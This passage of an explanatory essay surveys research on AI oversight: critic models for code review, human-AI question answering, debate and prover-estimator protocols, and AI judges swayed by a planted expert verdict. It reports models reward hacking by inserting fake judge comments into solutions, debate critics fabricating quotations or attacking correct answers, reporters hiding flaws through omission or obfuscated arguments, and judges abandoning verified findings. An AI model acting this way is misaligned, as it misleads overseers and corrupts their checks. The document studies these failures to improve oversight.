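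### Bugs caught and bugs invented

A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs and also invents more. CriticGPT's developers could adjust this balance. The system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + length bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus produced longer critiques that listed more real bugs but also more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which bonus size would help human raters most.

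For a later code reviewer, which handled more than 100,000 outside code changes a day by October 2025, OpenAI chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that developers bypass a noisy reviewer. They want each comment to have a high value of

P × saving − cost of checking − (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm

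where P is the chance that the comment is correct. Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10. A comment about a bug that would waste an hour is then worth making if P is above 21%. If the bug would waste only 15 minutes, P has to be above 60%.

This rule suits isolated bugs but could let through a bias made up of small errors in the same direction. If a report contains twenty small overstatements, the critic may find none of them worth a comment, just as auditors let through amounts that are individually too small to matter. The evaluator never learns about the suspicions the critic withheld.

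The argument for accepting a critic that finds fewer bugs but raises fewer false alarms is that an objection can't correct anything if nobody reads it. Suppose one critic raises 80 of 100 bugs along with 320 false alarms, and a tired developer checks half of its comments and fixes 40 bugs. Another critic raises 60 bugs and 20 false alarms, and the developer checks 90% of its comments and fixes 54 bugs.

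False alarms could plausibly make people pay less attention to an AI critic's comments, but this is largely untested. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers changed their code after 52.7% of comments, but that figure doesn't show whether they judged the other comments wrong or ignored them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a study of 4,335 code changes in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant. The code changes also took longer to complete. A direct test would vary the false-alarm rate and measure how many correct comments people still accept.

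### What people know and the model doesn't

A person and an AI can do well together even if the person never finds a fault in the AI's reasoning. Bowman and colleagues (2022) reported that people who could question a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On factual exam questions, people who reached the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong, and people who sent none did best. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's.

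Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, for a score of 47.5%. A chatbot is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person defers to the chatbot only when they don't know, the pair scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%. The person has corrected 12 of the chatbot's 40 errors per hundred questions, all on questions they could already answer alone.

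Now suppose a better chatbot is right 90% of the time and knows everything the person knows. All of its errors fall on questions where the person defers, so the pair also scores 90%. The correction share has dropped from 30% to zero, even though the person is doing what worked before.

The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern. The explanation also doesn't cover the other half of the 2022 study, where people answered questions about long stories they had no time to read. They couldn't have known those answers beforehand, and conversation length made no difference to their accuracy.

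### Two experiments on unfamiliar questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on topics most people know little about: contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI's answer was right 75% of the time. These experiments used errors the models made themselves, whereas those in the previous section planted a bias in the AI's recommendations.

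In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Half could first read AI-written arguments for both answers. The AI alone was right 75% of the time. People without the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the AI. People with the arguments were right 73% of the time, which didn't differ significantly from the AI's accuracy.

The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), gives enough detail to estimate how many errors people removed and added. The AI was wrong on one question per person, 192 in all, and people answered 72 of these correctly, removing 38% of the AI's errors. But their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must also have answered incorrectly about 100 times when the AI was right, adding more errors than they removed.

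Even the 38% overstates how well people spotted faults. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its responses. Those 40 cases make up 21% of the AI's errors. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deception.

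When the AI was wrong, people given arguments for both answers were right more often (p < 0.001), with no clear loss of accuracy when the AI was right. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it needs to be repeated. If an AI's errors all leaned one way, such arguments could reduce the remaining bias a good deal while barely changing overall accuracy. The arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate overall, perhaps because trusting the AI was a good policy when it was right three times out of four.

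The second experiment gave people more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain answered 48 questions each, and were asked to spend about 20 minutes researching each one. Everyone read GPT-4's answer and reasoning. Half also received six questions from GPT-4 to investigate so they could test its answer.

This guidance had no overall benefit. People who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others (p = 0.19). They did slightly worse than the others in the first of two waves (72% compared with 74%), but the difference disappeared in the second, when Recchia and colleagues paid a bonus for each correct answer and changed the instructions. A better critic might have helped more, because the guidance was poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions in the guidance would help a non-expert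 find the right answer.

Participants stated their confidence before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after their research. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. In terms of the earlier formula, their research reduced the discount d but left the bias in place.

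Ten other people researched the questions without any AI help and also scored 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two did worse than almost all of those 106. The group is too small to show whether seeing the AI's answer held people back.

Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple methods and questions with two possible answers. Most of their participants were not experts, and the models were from 2023. Today's models know more, so a person can probably correct them from memory on fewer questions.

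### Showing evidence without a verdict

If people become too confident after reading an AI's conclusion, it might help to show them only the evidence it found. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with an assistant that searches the web to check facts in AI-written sentences. It quotes evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different people and compared how accurately each group judged 280 sentences where the assistant was unsure and its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time.

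When the assistant was right, people who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. But when the assistant was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. People who saw only the search results and quoted evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the assistant was right and 64.0% when it was wrong, close to the 61.5% for people without help in those cases. So seeing only the evidence helped people when the assistant was right and didn't mislead them when it was wrong, but it didn't clearly help them catch errors they would have missed alone.

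The evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences after the same pool of people had gained practice. Their unaided accuracy across all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing them the assistant's full output, including its confidence, now made them less accurate overall. A company that measured a critic's value with new staff could therefore overestimate how much it helps experienced staff.

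### Flaws that critics overlook

Training on planted flaws could give a critic the same blind spots as the people who plant them. Contractors can insert only bugs they can think of, and they then reward critiques that mention those bugs. McAleese and colleagues tested part of this concern using bugs that ChatGPT had made. Their critic found more of these bugs and raised fewer false ones than a ChatGPT model trained with similar resources. But human raters had already noticed all of these bugs, so the test couldn't show how well the critic finds the kinds of bugs that people miss.

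More recent systems are clearly weak at noticing missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI reviewers on them. The best caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found a similar gain from pooling, with the best model catching 71.6% of planted errors and all models together catching 83.3%. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so pooling may also produce many more bad objections.

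*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in AI judges of clinical notes. Five kinds of fix, including different prompts and more votes, did not make the judges usable for detecting omissions. The paper cites an earlier study of a different medical task in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, though only a quarter to a third of each.

The weakness may not be permanent. Saunders and colleagues trained their models on human criticisms, and most of the models' own criticisms pointed out omissions from the summary. None of the five remedies for the clinical judges involved retraining them. Until critics improve, a biased reporter's safest option is probably to leave out the failed test, since a false claim about it would give the critic something to quote. A model trained to satisfy such a critic might learn to omit failed tests, though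 none of these studies tested this.

A critic may also share blind spots with the model it reviews. OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer use the same underlying model. Developers changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on AI-written changes, compared with 53% on human-written ones, and Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains about as effective on both. But neither figure reflects bugs that both the writer and the reviewer miss. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computing time, its ability to find known bugs fell more for AI-written code than for human-written code.

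### Reading a short list as a complete one

A list of criticisms can also steer people away from flaws that aren't on it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers did 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems, some alone and others starting from a review by GPT-4. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised and looked mainly at the parts of the code it mentioned. GPT-4's reviews helped them find more minor problems but didn't increase the number of serious ones they found.

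So the help reduced the number of minor problems left in the code, but not the number of serious ones. That could lead to concealment at the next stage, but this is an inference because the experiment ended with the developers' reviews.

The developers didn't seem to believe that GPT-4's list was complete. They were no more confident in their reviews than when they worked alone, and neither that list nor one that named every planted problem saved them time. But a manager who receives the finished review can't tell which parts of the code got little attention. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee, though they didn't test whether teams do. They also report, without giving figures, that fewer approved changes have needed bug fixes later. Like the backchecks in Gujarat, these fixes can reveal what the review missed.

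## Debate: an opponent as the reviewer

CriticGPT learned from people who knew which bugs the code contained. Nobody has such an answer key for the hardest questions. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a reviewer that could do without one, because it would have the opposite interest to the reporter. Their method, debate, works like this:

1. One AI system, the reporter, answers a question and argues for its answer.
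2. A second system, often a copy of the same model, attacks that answer or defends a rival one.
3. The two exchange arguments for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge, a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides who is right.
5. In training, the side that convinces the judge earns a reward at the other's expense. The judge itself doesn't learn.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which has no opponent. A single system, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. In many experiments, researchers make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. In "open" consultancy, it defends whichever answer it chose.

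Like an AI critic, the opponent can't edit the report, so the judge sees the original claim next to the objection. Debate is meant to narrow the argument to something the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. The opponent says that one function returns a wrong value, the code's author defends it by citing a library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the live system runs a different version of that library, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

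### When opposite slants cancel

Each side has a reason to exaggerate, so debate adds a second slant to the first. Suppose the judge's leaning towards the reporter's answer is

p + (e₁ + s₁) − (e₂ + s₂)

where p is the judge's leaning before the debate, e₁ and e₂ are the sound evidence that the reporter and the opponent get across, and s₁ and s₂ are what each gains by mere persuasion. The judge accepts the answer if the total is positive.

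Suppose a wrong answer has 2 units of sound evidence for it and 5 against. If persuasion adds 4 units to each side's case and the judge starts level, the total is 2 + 4 − 5 − 4 = −3. The exaggerations cancel, and the judge rejects the answer on the evidence. But the total rises to +1, and the judge accepts the answer, if the opponent is unpersuasive (s₂ = 0), if the judge already favoured the answer (p = 4), or if the flaw takes so long to explain that the opponent gets across only 1 of its 5 units of evidence. As in the models of interested intermediaries, an opposite interest isn't enough on its own. Barring luck, cancellation also needs equally able sides, a level judge and a flaw that the opponent can show briefly.

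The early experiments gave debate an advantage by hiding information from the judge. In studies by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), the debaters had read a short story that the judge knew only through their quotations. The stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that many errors in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried tasks where the judge could see everything, judges with debate no longer consistently did better than judges who answered on their own. They still tended to do better than judges with a consultant, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant must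 defend a wrong answer half the time.

### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed both of those advantages. Their judge sees the whole problem and the proposed solution, and neither debater has to defend an answer it considers wrong. A strong model proposes a solution, and a critic running on the same model states whether it agrees and why. The two then exchange speeches, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from example grids. A follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added more than 700 maths problems.

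The scores below are macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct solutions and a score for recognising wrong ones. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.42.

| Task | Strong model, judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
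| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
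| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight settings, by 2.5 to 10.9 points of plain accuracy. In maths, though, part of that lead comes from consultancy making the judges worse. All three maths judges did worse when a consultant defended the solution than when they saw the solution alone, and the gpt-oss judge did as well with the bare answer as with a full debate.

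Elasky and colleagues also measured false acceptances and false rejections separately. In the three code and logic settings where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions and hardly changed how often they rejected right ones. The paper reports that false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, apparently as a share of all verdicts. Calculating back from the changes in accuracy, judges rejected roughly 24 to 28 more of every 100 wrong solutions than they did under consultancy.

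The direction of the correction depended on the judge. Compared with seeing the answer alone, seeing the critic's opening made the larger Qwen judge accept wrong programs 35 points less often. The Opus judge had been too strict, and the opening made it accept correct programs 33 points more often and wrong ones 8.5 points more often.

Such measurements depend on a correct answer key. In earlier runs by Elasky and colleagues on another programming benchmark, judges who saw a debate accepted 90% of the solutions labeled wrong, compared with 30% for judges who didn't. The researchers traced the difference to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and an automated review flagged problems in 57% of that benchmark's tasks.

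The follow-up concludes that the judges were likely just rubber-stamping the critic's verdicts much of the time. Where debate helped, their scores were within 0.03 of the critic's own. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall, the share of cases it recognised correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is probably because the critic erred on harder questions. The critics' mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong solutions, so the remaining bias still favoured the reporter. When the critic missed a flaw, the judge received the flawed solution with the critic's endorsement as well as the reporter's.

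Some judges also checked less when a critic was present. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the code itself in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. The judge resembles the manager who stops discounting the report because somebody has reviewed it, except that the gpt-oss critic was no more accurate than the judge.

Debate helps a stronger judge less. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model, debate's lead over consultancy on code shrank from 0.140 to 0.033. The debate score stayed at about 0.84, while the judge's score without a critic rose to nearly that level.

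One commenter on the follow-up objected that a critic who may agree isn't an opponent. This matters for the cancellation argument because the critic had no opposite slant to cancel the reporter's bias. The study shows that a weak judge benefits from a more accurate second opinion, but the speeches added nothing to that opinion. In the three code and logic settings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the speeches 94 to 99% of the time.

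### Using the judge's verdict as a training reward

Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models on the verdicts, so their results don't show what happens when the reporter learns from the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used an answer key only to measure the results.

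When the judge alone scored the solutions, the model learned to fool it. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained fake comments from the judge or an opponent. The judge's own written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model also played an opponent. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If a share r of the votes went to the solution, the reporter earned r and the opponent earned 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone, and then held steady instead of falling. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and that result. The two-point gain is based on only a handful of training runs. The steady accuracy is probably more valuable,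 because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

Although the two sides were copies of one model, the opponent soon won almost every debate in early runs without a word limit, because long critiques swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by capping critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words. They also instructed the opponent to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for attacking, and by late in training it rarely conceded. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it made up quotations and misreadings. Letting the reporter reply helped in that setting, though its rebuttals also began to use capital letters and accusations.

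Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts correlated with the truth. That correlation falls whether the judge becomes too lenient or too harsh, so it doesn't show which way the remaining errors leaned. Wells, Velja and colleagues measured the direction of the errors in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026) and found the opposite of the usual bias. Their judge increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn everything in strong language. In the version with two critiques, the critic would first call a solution correct and then attack it in the final turn, when the reporter could no longer reply.

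Even so, the reporter's answers kept improving, and with the weaker of two judges they ended up better than under consultancy. Training can tolerate a harsh judge because it compares several answers to the same question. If the critic lowers every score by the same amount, the best answer still scores highest. A manager who has to approve or block a single checkout page has nothing to compare it with and would reject good work. The researchers ran each method only once and put more effort into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts.

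It isn't clear whether the critic has to learn alongside the reporter. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) sampled many answers and kept those the judge rated highest. More rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit, but optimising the critic as well added almost nothing. Kenton and colleagues, however, found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic was no better than none. One possible reason for the difference is that sampling finds only tricks the reporter already uses occasionally, while training can develop new ones that a fixed critic has never encountered.

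Training may also change what the parties offer as evidence. Arnesen, Rein and Michael found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that debaters quoted more from the source text as training went on, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. That is encouraging, but a debater trained to win can still benefit from whatever the judge fails to notice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimisation concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If this holds for debate, training could lead debaters to conceal flaws in their arguments.

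### Judges who already have an opinion

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied debates in which the judge starts out favoring one side. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Each judge picked the statement they believed, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and picked again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. About half of the judges held a mistaken general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed, which made the false statement sound more plausible.

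The five human experiments had 507 participants. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. When the final question was about a related statement instead of the debated one, judges were right 58.4% of the time, which could be due to chance.

The contrast between debate and consultancy is weaker than it looks. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so confused judges guessing at random would also have improved, to about 50%. The two groups' final scores differ by only nine points, and the percentages imply group sizes of about 92 and 80 judges, too few to rule out chance. Better evidence comes from combining the debate group with the people who read a debate before a group discussion. About 61% of this combined group chose correctly after the debate, which is hard to explain by random guessing.

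Carro and colleagues also ran more than 40 experiments with AI judges. Without any planted beliefs, the results varied by model:

| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Most of these judges could already answer the questions correctly before the debate, so they had much less room to improve than the human participants. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, was fairly accurate before the debate but no better than chance afterwards.

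The researchers gave AI judges a mistaken opinion by describing it in their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed under debate (52.3% to 50.8%), but judges with a correct belief improved from 91% to 93%, while judges with a mistaken one fell from 13% to 8%. Both groups seem to have found support for what they already believed. Under consultancy, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% in the first group and rose from 11% to 21% in the second, as one would expect if judges moved towards the view of a consultant who was wrong half the time.

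Other models changed their answers more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a mistaken belief improved from 4% correct to 20%, though it was still usually wrong. The instructions may partly explain why judges kept their mistaken beliefs, since they told judges to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change their minds if given a good enough reason. A judge that kept its belief may just have been following the first instruction.

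In the hybrid method, each human participant read a debate and then discussed it with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. The share of correct choices rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and 57.1% after the discussion, but neither increase was significant. Discussion among people didn't help either, with 63.0% of choices correct before it and 62.2% after. Combining people's separate verdicts, weighted by confidence, did best, with the share correct rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

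Carro and colleagues measured accuracy and changes of mind, not how much of a reporter's bias survived. One debater always defended the truth and the other a falsehood, so the bias at issue was the judge's. The debaters didn't know what the judge believed. A debater who did could tailor its case to that belief, which would probably make the judge's initial bias more damaging.

### Flaws too long to explain

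The word limits that restrained Kenton and colleagues' critic also stopped it from explaining subtle errors. In a separate test, they rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, as determined by the answer key. This critic improved slowly, while another with the same starting abilities, rewarded only for telling right solutions from wrong ones, learned to do so quickly. The cancellation argument needs an opponent that can both recognize a wrong answer and show that it is wrong, which are different skills.

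A dishonest reporter can widen the difference on purpose. In recursive debate, the reporter splits a claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and the process repeats until the judge can check what is left. Suppose a reporter splits a false claim into 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, in such a way that nobody can tell which one. The opponent knows there is a flaw but has a 1% chance of picking it. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. The judge can't just reject all such arguments, because an honest reporter with 100 true subclaims may look the same. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation arose in earlier debate experiments without anyone planning it.

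Their solution, prover-estimator debate, changes what each side has to do:

1. The prover, who is the reporter, splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, who is the opponent, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins.

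The estimator no longer has to find the false subclaim. In the example, it can give each of the 100 subclaims a 99% probability. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it can't show that any of these numbers is wrong. If the subclaims were independent, the whole argument would have a 37% chance of being sound (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the prover has failed to establish the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold its own on average against a dishonest prover while using about as much computing effort, so it needs roughly the same ability as the prover instead of unlimited ability.

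Honest reporters with delicate arguments are at a disadvantage. Even if all 100 subclaims are true, the estimator may still assign each a 99% probability, and the prover gains almost nothing by showing that one of them should be 100%. The honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't flip when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. For code, this might mean having enough overlapping tests that no single one is decisive. The protocol is designed to err towards rejection, so it rejects true claims along with false ones when no stable argument exists.

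The 2025 proof defined stability incorrectly, a mistake the researchers corrected in July 2026. In practice, subclaims are rarely independent, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that debate does not yet have a good way to combine correlated evidence. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on long reading tasks. They report misaligned incentives even though they had matched the rewards to the theory.

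### When the judge errs in one direction

All of these protocols end with a question to the judge, and the theory usually assumes that the judge answers correctly or errs only at random. Irving argues that systematic human bias can break debate even before we consider how well the debaters play. For example, many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for safety research done by AI. Irving writes that people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work, so the judge may share the reporter's bias. In the sum above, p would then be positive in debate after debate, and the opponent would have to overcome it each time.

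*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), looks for a protocol that works despite some of these errors. It assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which ones. The opponent may overrule the human's answers using any rule that would affect no more than that fraction of questions. If the debaters have unlimited ability, the reporter can win only with an argument that would hold up under any such set of errors.

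The difficulty is deciding which questions to count. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally encounter. Trained debaters may end up asking very different questions, and if these all fall within that 1%, the judge will be wrong every time, even though the 1% figure is still accurate for ordinary questions.

A reader of the post pointed out that the questions bearing on any one dispute are a tiny fraction of all questions. An opponent who picks its rule after hearing the dispute could therefore overrule every answer that matters, and an honest reporter would lose. Another reader asked how to measure ε when there are no known answers to compare with. One suggestion in reply was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on some of the questions. Another was to raise ε until debate stops producing useful work and then lower it a little, which bases the allowance for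 human error on how much debate can tolerate rather than on how often people are actually wrong.

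## AI judges that see an earlier verdict

The weak AI judges in Elasky and colleagues' debates mostly repeated the critic's verdict, but they could only read text. A judge that can open the files, query the database and run the tests can check whether a reviewer is right. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether this access makes a judge independent of the reviewer's conclusion.

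### Planting a verdict

Four models acted as judges: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each graded about 980 finished attempts by AI agents to arrange files, change databases, research questions on the web, work in a command-line terminal or fix bugs in real software. Automatic checks supplied the right answers. For each attempt, the experiment went as follows:

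1. The judge investigates and decides three times whether the agent succeeded. The majority counts as its own verdict.
2. The researchers add a sentence to the judge's instructions. It states that a domain expert has already reviewed the attempt and confidently reached the opposite verdict, but gives no reasons.
3. The judge investigates and decides three more times.

The planted verdict always contradicts the judge's own, so it is false when the judge was right and true when the judge was wrong. A harmful flip changes a correct verdict to a wrong one, and a helpful flip does the reverse.

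| Judge | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 76% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 72% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 71% | 63% |

All four judges gave up wrong verdicts at a higher rate than correct ones, so the evidence had some influence. But they started with about three times as many correct verdicts as wrong ones, and three of them ended up less accurate. Opus fell from the most accurate judge to the least accurate after seeing the planted verdict.

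Sonnet's low rate of harmful flips comes largely from the bug fixes, where it changed only 3% of its correct verdicts. Sonnet had written those fixes itself, which may have made it less likely to change its verdicts on them. Excluding the bug fixes, its rate is 20%.

### Why the judges gave way

Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, compare each judge's investigations with and without the planted verdict. In 67 to 75% of the Claude judges' harmful flips, the judge had gathered the right evidence and reached the right conclusion, then overruled itself. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and correct, then failed the agent, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." The other two judges more often stopped investigating early or made up a reason to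 agree.

A judge that is right three times out of four should usually defer to an expert who is right 95% of the time, and the judges couldn't have known that the expert didn't exist. That doesn't justify the database verdict, because the judge had already checked every requirement.

The Claude judges flipped slightly more often after investigations with more steps. The correlation is weak (about 0.2), and hard cases probably cause both long investigations and doubt.

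The wording of the earlier verdict made a big difference. In a separate test, Sonnet marked which kinds of error it saw in failed attempts. It marked 65% of the kinds it had previously left unmarked after a note with the claim that every kind was present, and 22% after a request to check for them. Attributing the claim to a domain expert had about twice the effect of attributing it to another AI judge (80% compared with 38%). The test had no answer key, so some of the extra marks may have been right, but the results suggest that a reviewer who wants the judge to keep reasoning should give it questions instead of conclusions.

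In four of the five kinds of task, false reports of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false reports of success did. For web research, the rates were 53% and 14%. This is somewhat reassuring, because leftover bias usually favors the reporter. But in bug fixing, the task most like the checkout page, false reports of success overturned more correct verdicts (36%) than false reports of failure did (21%).

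### What a judge loses by ignoring reviewers

An obvious remedy is to tell the judge to ignore earlier verdicts. Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet:

- a one-line instruction not to defer to any stated verdict
- a checklist that requires the judge to cite evidence for every requirement
- a "learned skill", which is a short guide to careful checking drawn from the judge's past runs
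- a second pass that overturns any failing verdict that doesn't cite a specific failure

The learned skill cut harmful flips from 18% to 8% and helpful flips from 30% to 13%. Both fell by slightly more than half, so the judge changed its answer less often whether the earlier verdict was true or false, and got no better at telling which it was.

This is hard to avoid because true and false verdicts are worded the same way. To keep only the good corrections, the judge would have to check for itself whether the reviewer is right, and it doesn't always do so even when it reaches the correct answer. Across the four judges, only a third of helpful flips came from a new and decisive check. In one case, an agent had claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked the judge. Without the planted verdict, the judge assumed the claim was true, but with it,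 the judge found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film wasn't listed. In another 29% of helpful flips, the judge deferred to the verdict and happened to be right, and in the rest it reinterpreted evidence it already had.

Whether a remedy is worth using depends on how good the reviewer is. Suppose the judge starts with 75 correct verdicts out of 100, the reviewer is right a share r of the time on every kind of case, and a reviewer who agrees with the judge changes nothing. Then

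change in correct verdicts = 25 × r × helpful flip rate − 75 × (1 − r) × harmful flip rate

The last two columns below apply this formula to the measured flip rates.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Change if reviewer is right 50% of the time | Change if reviewer is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −3.0 | +3.3 |
| One-line instruction | 5% | 12% | −0.4 | +1.7 |
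| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | −3.6 | +1.4 |
| Learned skill | 8% | 13% | −1.4 | +1.4 |
| Second pass | 16% | 29% | −2.4 | +3.4 |

The one-line instruction prevents most of the damage when the reviewer is no better than chance, but when the reviewer is good, the instruction and the learned skill each remove about half of the benefit or more. As with the manager's discount, the right amount of trust depends on how good the reviewer is. The benefit also shrinks if the reviewer and the judge tend to make the same mistakes, since the reviewer will then often be wrong on the cases where the judge needs help.

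### Old labels and silent records

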